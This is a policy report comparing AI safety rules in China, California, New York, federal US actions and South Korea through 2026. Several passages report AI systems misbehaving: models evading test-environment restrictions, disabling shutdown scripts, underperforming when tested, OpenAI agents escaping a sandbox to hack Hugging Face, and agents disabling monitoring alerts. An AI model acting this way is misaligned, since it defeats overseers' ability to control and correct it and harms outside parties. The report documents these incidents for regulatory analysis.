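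In March 2026 several agencies issued final measures on AI ethics review. These are less conspicuous than the other rules but may matter more for frontier development, because they cover research and development, while the filing procedure applies only once a company opens a service to the public. According to Latham & Watkins, organizations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work, and certain high-risk activities affecting human behavior, emotions or health also need outside expert review. But the company's own committee does most of the reviewing, and the review triggers that Latham & Watkins list do not include weapons or loss of control.

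### Millions of removals

China has enforced its AI rules on a larger scale than any other jurisdiction. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and penalized 3,700 accounts. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, a later campaign had acted against more than 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

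The later campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. The CAC's published examples included sexually explicit agents and accounts that used AI to copy the faces and voices of public figures. The local office in Beijing had platforms upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, while Shanghai's pushed platforms to audit themselves. Shanghai's regulator had already run special enforcement actions in the generative AI sector in late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

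The CAC has enforced the labeling measures against large companies too. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reported that it sanctioned two products owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for breaking them. The products were Jianying, a popular video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator.

Xinhua's figures include no fines and no cases of a developer failing to test for dangerous capabilities. Most of the 5.61 million removals were penalties for what people did with AI tools. The removals are good evidence that the CAC can make platforms act quickly, but they show little about the supervision of frontier models.

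### Do these count as AI safety rules?

The filing procedure falls short of the EU's safety duties. Its 31 risks do not include help with making biological or chemical weapons, or a model acting against its operators. A model that was excellent at breaking into power grids could pass every sampling test if its answers were politically acceptable and otherwise lawful. In its 2024 document, TC260 does ask providers to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to make malware or weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these risks.

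In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of its testing environment, according to The Straits Times. A question bank would not reveal this, because such behavior appears only when a model has tools and a task to complete.

Chinese officials have written most about dangers of this kind in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 publishes under the CAC's guidance and has revised every year since September 2024. The first edition included a scenario in which future AI acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a sudden leap in intelligence to the start of that scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. It also covers flaws in models and data, misuse in applications,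 and wider effects on employment and ethics, and it warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence through a standards body while it was in no hurry to write new binding rules.

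TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.0 in September 2026 and is much more concrete. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or control. Yet it ranks promoting innovation as the first priority, and it remains guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard for assessing companies.

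Specialists disagree about how much weight such documents deserve. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat version 2.0 as an account by China's most influential standards body of how the country's experts understand AI risks. They find growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information content. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects statements of similar concerns by prominent Chinese experts. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of extinction in the short and long term. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said at a conference in Shanghai that AI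 should always remain under human control.

China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. It rejects the view that they are converging, and names Sheehan among those who have argued for it. Part of the dispute is over the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and which Chinese officials apply to political stability as readily as to accidents. Even Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls on chips among the safety risks of AI. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describe "information guidance" as part of China's AI strategy and warn that Chinese models can spread the country's information controls abroad. They also warn of easy access to dangerous information, so a model with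 strict political controls doesn't necessarily have strict controls on other content.

China Media Project is the better source on the rules in force, but Sheehan and Singer better explain what Chinese experts worry about. It is unclear whether those worries will turn into law. TC260 has turned guidance into requirements before. Companies had to satisfy its 2024 technical document to get a filing number, even though the document was never a statute. If the CAC added a few hundred questions on virology and a test of how an agent behaves under pressure, it would have a pre-release check on dangerous capabilities that neither the EU nor Biden's order provided for. The CAC has the staff and legal power to do this, and companies are used to the procedure. But it has not done so in any published rule, although three editions of the framework have appeared since 2024.

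Companies therefore largely decide for themselves what to do about extreme risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Chinese companies had recently become more serious about safety. Her recent examples include the internet company Tencent, which published an 81-page report with outside evaluations of frontier risks, and DeepSeek, which hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. She also cited an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a state-linked institute tested fifteen models and in July 2025 rated nine of them as medium risk, but it left most of its results anonymous, so customers could not avoid the worse models.

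### What China can show about democracies

No election in China can bring a party with the opposite view of AI to power, so the country's rules never faced the kind of change of power that ended Biden's executive order on AI. Their survival through 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether a parliament's rules would survive such a change.

China shares the democracies' fear of falling behind in AI, so it offers a chance to see how that pressure works without elections. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. That year, Geopolitechs found the government much more cautious about regulating AI than it had been a few years before. The State Council did not explain the omission, and one country's timetable proves little. But the omission came in the year the United States turned to deregulation, and without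 a change of government in China, which suggests that economic competition alone can slow AI legislation. If so, democracies could retreat from AI rules together even when their elections go different ways.

The competition did not stop all new rules. In the same period, the government finished the labeling measures, raised fines and regulated companion chatbots, while Chinese developers went on making the best models with downloadable weights. A government can evidently require clearance before release and remain competitive. This may be partly because the checks do little to limit capability. A company has to filter a chatbot's answers, but it can train as large a model as it likes. China has not tried mandatory tests for loss of control, with the power to stop a release, which might be a heavier burden.

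Chinese policy does not simply follow the American debate either. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development with China's cooperation. In response, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. But in November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, Caixin reported.

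That law could affect the democracies indirectly. Opponents of regulation in the United States often argue that the country cannot slow down because China will not, and Thorbecke thinks that Chinese safety research weakens this argument. Opponents in any democracy with an AI industry can make the same argument. A binding Chinese rule on frontier models would weaken it in all of these countries, while a Chinese decision to drop such a rule would strengthen it.

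## US states legislate while Washington tries to override them, 2025–2026

Some US states have also adopted binding rules on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. By October 2026, Illinois also had a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law matters most in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

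### SB 53: companies must keep their own promises

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, to enact AI safety rules. The legislature passed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts to recommend something he could accept. Wiener's new bill passed the state Senate 37–0, but legislators kept narrowing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

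The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and some leading models fall below it because their developers now need less compute. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

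The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The developer's model must contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

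Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, but smaller developers have to include little more than contact details, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

They must also publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what protections they then apply, how they secure unreleased weights and how they respond to incidents. The framework has to cover models that the company uses only internally, which matters because a company can run its strongest model on its own research for months before selling it to anyone. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment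 of the risks from internal use.

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. It sets no limit on how much risk a company may take. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's weakness is that a company can write a framework so vague that it is hard to violate, and lawyers have a strong incentive to recommend one.

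The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and 0.002 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. The EU can fine such companies up to 3 percent of turnover. California's limit applies to each violation, so repeated violations could cost more, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against large developers.

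Employees may be a better source of pressure. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

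### The RAISE Act: California's law with a regulator attached

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature finished the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

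The amendment replaced much of the bill's text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, while the final version uses SB 53's definitions. MultiState found no third-party audits or whistleblower protections in the final version, though earlier drafts had included both. The fines are also lower than in the original proposal. The table compares the New York and California laws, using the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

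| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
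| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The new office could make New York's law stronger than California's, since California gave its emergency office much narrower powers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file that names its main owners and contacts for officials. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day without a filing. Filing only registers the developer, and nobody tests the model first. But the office can write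 rules and may consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It belongs to the department that supervises banks and insurers, which has long experience of examining large companies.

Companies that operate nationally will probably follow New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere, because keeping a separate 15-day procedure for California would save them little. This is a guess, since New York's law does not yet apply to anyone.

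### The Hugging Face attack

The first serious test of SB 53 came about half a year after the law took effect. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

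SB 53 did not cover the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener considered this a mistake. The law's definitions of four kinds of critical safety incident help explain the gap. Two require death or bodily injury, one from theft of or tampering with a model's weights and the other from loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which is subject to the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs a few million dollars is none of these three. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could easily dispute both conditions.

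A later disclosure looks closer to the fourth kind. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Only a court or a clearer statute can settle whether that amounts to deception with a materially increased catastrophic risk.

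California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued, asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. In the complaint, he says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he accuses it of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

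The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part, but Bonta would have had a case even without it. His lawsuit is good evidence that a state can act against a frontier developer, but weaker evidence that the new safety law works.

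A complaint by an outside group fits SB 53 much better. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which the law penalizes. Bonta said that month that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

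Eleven months on, California is still deciding how to apply its new law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. The law gives California's Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It does not require a similar review of the definition of an incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

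### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override these laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. SB 53 includes a clause that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The president can't preempt state laws by executive order. He can tell federal officials to sue a state or withhold money, but a state law stays in force until Congress or a court removes it.

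The first attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with almost every Republican senator voting against their own party's measure. Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption language again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress again did not adopt it.

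Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and put some federal broadband money at risk for states that had them. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. She had already agreed to weaken it, and the order may have made California's wording look like the safer choice. The order also left SB 53 in place, and California was still implementing it in November 2026.

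A more serious proposal appeared on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) called the proposal bipartisan, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also described the preemption as limited to laws on development. That limit would spare many state rules on how businesses use AI, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act are clearly laws on development.

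In exchange, the 269-page draft required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither state requires this much, and SB 53 only makes a company describe how it uses outside assessors. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risk could have preferred the draft, at least on paper, to the laws it would suspend. But a single federal rule is easier to lose. If the auditors turned out to be weak, or a later administration ignored their findings, no state could have stepped in until the three-year freeze ended.

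Few people who weren't involved in drafting the bargain seem to have liked it. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little against the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July lawmakers introduced part of the plan as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with audits and incident reporting for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

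House plans from November 2026, which have not become law, would set a federal minimum and keep stronger state laws in force. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours. The June draft would have suspended New York's deadline.

By early December 2026, no attempt at preemption had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even though a president and the leaders of the House had tried to override them. But under pressure, the states' governors had already removed much of what the industry disliked. Newsom vetoed the stronger version of California's law, and Hochul had New York's rewritten to match the weaker one.

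### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The administration's position changed in 2026 because of a new AI model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to a group of trusted partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities.

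For a few weeks in 2026, the White House considered ideas it would have rejected in 2025. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration planned to issue an executive order on 21 May, with a signing ceremony for technology executives, but canceled at the last minute. Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who still had considerable influence from outside the White House, had intervened before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

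Accounts differ on how much stricter the abandoned order was than the final one. Axios described it as having stricter requirements and reported that some officials had pushed for a mandatory system. CSIS compared a leaked draft with the final text and found them largely alike. Sharing was voluntary in both, but the draft gave the government 90 days of early access and the final order gave it 30. The abandoned order therefore seems to have been a voluntary arrangement with a longer access period rather than a licensing requirement, although officials may have discussed tougher versions that never leaked.

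Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under it, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Federal agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

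The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for that language. It prevents agencies from using the order as the legal basis for requiring a license, but it does not bind Congress, and Trump or a later president could replace it with another order.

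CSIS concluded that Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The analysts also doubted that the agencies in charge had enough technical expertise, but they called the order "a tentative step in the right direction".

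Later events are stronger evidence of a real change. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, and that there were reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission probe of major developers. Conner called the administration's new arrangements a de facto licensing system. The government had made Anthropic suspend access to a model, so it was no longer leaving frontier developers alone.

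On the law, though, CSIS has the better argument. Developers can refuse early access under the June order without breaking any rule, whereas withholding test results violated Biden's order. Federal officials probably see more of the leading models now than they did in January 2025, though they have less legal right to. A frightening capability prompted the reversal, rather than an election or another country's example. Other governments can read about the same capability, so an event like Mythos could push several countries toward stricter policy at once, just as shared economic pressure could push them away from it.

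### The midterm elections

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. A majority in either chamber is enough to block a bill, so a moratorium like that of 2025, with no federal safety rules in return, is now very unlikely to pass. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters of the June draft or the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce them unless they can attach them to another bill in the last weeks of the session.

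The result does not give the United States a federal AI safety law. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto one, and an override would take two thirds of both chambers, including a great many Republicans. He can also keep the December 2025 order against state laws, send the Justice Department to court over them, and leave federal testing voluntary, all without a vote in Congress.

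Democrats are also divided over preemption. Trahan signed on to three years of preemption in exchange for audits, and a similar deal could return with stronger federal duties or a shorter freeze. State legislators can act before this is settled. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.

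## South Korea's AI Basic Act comes into force, January 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, even though Korean and American companies had asked for more time. Its safety duties for frontier models start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same threshold as California's, but when the law took effect, the ministry in charge believed that no model anywhere met the criteria for those duties. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

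### From vote to starting date

The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, according to the English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025). Trump had revoked Biden's AI order the day before. The timing was a coincidence, but the Korean government made its later decisions about the Act knowing that US policy had changed.

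The Act leaves most details to an enforcement decree, which the government can write and amend without a vote in the National Assembly. Lee (2026) considers the preparations insufficient in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published it only on 8 September. A revised draft came out on 12 November for 40 days of comment, and the final decree took effect together with the Act.

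South Korea also changed presidents in 2025. The Assembly had impeached Yoon Suk Yeol in the same month that it passed the Act, and Lee Jae Myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election that June. His government kept the Act and its starting date. The Act was more likely to survive this change than US AI rules were to survive the change from Biden to Trump, because the Democratic Party already had a majority in the Assembly that passed it.

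### Why a law to promote AI has safety duties

Lee reports that Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes the AI industry. The Act provides for national AI plans, a presidential council, help with research, data and training, and support for startups and companies expanding abroad. Even its enforcement decree, which sets out the regulatory details, puts promotion ahead of regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

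The government included safety duties because it thinks people have to trust AI before they will use it. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters that the goal was not to stop AI development but to let people use AI "with a sense of trust" (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Koreans had reasons to distrust AI. In January 2021, a chatbot called iLuda was suspended within weeks of launch because of its abusive language. In 2024, a scandal broke over Telegram users who had made sexually explicit AI images, mostly of underage girls.

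Cases like these are good reasons to label AI images, but they have little to do with frontier models. In September 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a worldwide slowdown, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, rejected one for Korea's frontier AI, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. He argued that slowing down is an option for a leading country but not for one still catching up. He also wanted effective safeguards. The government kept its safety rules despite the fear of falling behind, which is supposed to make democracies drop them, though the rules had placed little burden on the industry so far.

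### Labels for generative AI

The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to those that build products or services on someone else's AI. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users in Korea. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or more than a million daily users in Korea.

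The labeling duties affect the most companies. Anyone who offers a service based on generative AI must tell users so in advance, for instance on the screen or in the terms of service, and must label what the AI generates. The label can be visible or machine-readable, such as a watermark, but a company that uses a watermark must also show users a readable notice once. Deepfakes always need a notice that people can recognize, and the ministry's guidelines call for a logo throughout a generated video. The duty falls on the company that provides the service, not on the developer of the underlying model. Companies are exempt if the use of AI is obvious or if they use it only for internal work.

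Lee uses xAI's model Grok to show how little a label can do for a victim. In January 2026, Grok could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would only have required xAI to mark the pictures as AI-generated. Korean prosecutors can do more under the law on sexual violence, which allows prison sentences for people who make such images.

### High-impact AI

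High-impact AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems, is AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and is used in listed areas such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending. Companies that develop or use it must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, have people supervise it, and keep records of these measures for five years.

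A company has to decide for itself, before launch, whether its system is high-impact. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that under the guidelines, the company checks first whether the system is used in a listed area and then whether it could do serious harm there. A system usually falls outside the category if a person with real authority makes the final decision after reviewing its output, and doesn't simply approve everything.

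In January 2026 the ministry said that no Korean service was high-impact, though fully self-driving cars might be in the future. This is surprising because Korean banks and employers use AI, and it suggests that the ministry is very generous about what counts as human review.

Ten months later, companies and lawyers still disagreed about what the Act covers. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, warned that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications could argue that it has no duties under the Act because it provides loans, not AI, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The applicant might never learn that an AI had assessed the application. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, objected that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as services for customers, and asked for 19 changes to the law, as reported by 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지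 규제?*. The government had started revising the guidelines on high-impact AI in September, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026).

### Safety duties for high-performance AI

Article 32 contains the duties for frontier models, which Korean officials call high-performance AI. Under the final decree it applies only if a system meets all three of these criteria:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it.
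2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have widespread and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The criteria were still the same in November 2026, according to 김's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026). The first criterion in the decree is a total of 10^26 operations, but several English summaries, including Lee's and Eichen's, give it as 10^26 operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

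This test is narrower than the EU's presumption at 10^25 operations, which the Commission can supplement by designating models below the threshold. In Korea, a model must pass the compute threshold and also meet further criteria, so Article 32 would not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was.

The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through to use, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The ministry explained how in guidelines released on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the guidelines, the developer looks for errors, bias, security flaws and ways to misuse the model, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team tests. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses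 how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is, and updates the assessment every three months. Plans to reduce more serious risks go through a more demanding approval process. The group then repeats the assessment to see whether the plan worked.

The guidelines give the developer three months to submit its documents after it determines that a model meets the criteria. The developer has one month to submit additional documents if a later change increases the risk or if it discovers a new risk. As in California, the developer does not need government approval before releasing the model, and it decides how much risk is acceptable.

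Because the guidelines are not binding, the ministry drafted a notice in 2026 that would make the details of Article 32 enforceable. The notice was still a draft on 24 August, when the Business Software Alliance (2026), a lobby group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, filed comments on it with the ministry. The draft sets the same three reporting deadlines as the guidelines. A developer must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, its initial response within seven days of that first report, and the outcome within 15 days of the first report. The last report must explain the cause, the extent of the damage, how the company removed any remaining risk and how it will prevent a repeat.

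No other frontier law has such a short general deadline. New York's, at 72 hours, comes closest.

The draft's definition of an incident is also broad. It includes any AI system failure that violates someone's fundamental rights, which under the Korean constitution include privacy and property. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, might therefore have to be reported in Korea if the model met the three criteria. The Business Software Alliance objected that companies could not tell which incidents were serious enough to report. It asked for a definition based on death, serious injury or major property damage, which would make the Korean rule more like California's and probably exclude the Hugging Face attack.

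The group's objection about modified models is stronger. The draft counts all compute related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, except operations that did not really improve the model. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and a Korean company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, a term the draft does not define, the Korean company takes on all the duties of Article 32. These include assessing risks from the original training, which the company had no part in and knows little about. The American developer, which did 94 percent of the training, has no duties.

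### "All roar, no bite"

The science ministry can request documents, inspect companies and order them to correct violations. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every thirteen seconds. California's maximum fine is about fifty times as high, and the EU's is higher still.

Even these fines are suspended. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations, corrective orders and fines. It would investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Eichen describes a narrower grace period, in which the ministry suspends only fines and can still issue corrective orders. Shin & Kim's account is probably right, because it cites the ministry's press releases and Jie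 also reports that the ministry would not investigate. A company that ignored Article 32 in 2026 therefore faced almost no risk of enforcement outside those exceptional cases.

The harshest criticism came before the law took effect, when Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the September 2025 draft decree made the law largely symbolic by delaying its consequences and limiting its scope. The ministry wrote in its own documents that the grace period would have the same effect as a regulatory moratorium. It also declined to add any areas to the list for high-impact AI and set the compute threshold at ten times the EU's. Min saw the government's decision to rename the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee as a sign of its priorities, and expected meaningful oversight of AI to come from Korea's data protection law instead.

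The ministry did not really deny that the law was light. Kim called it a starting point and said it had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", not because it was perfect. Officials also called the frontier duties a world first, which is true only among countries, because the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

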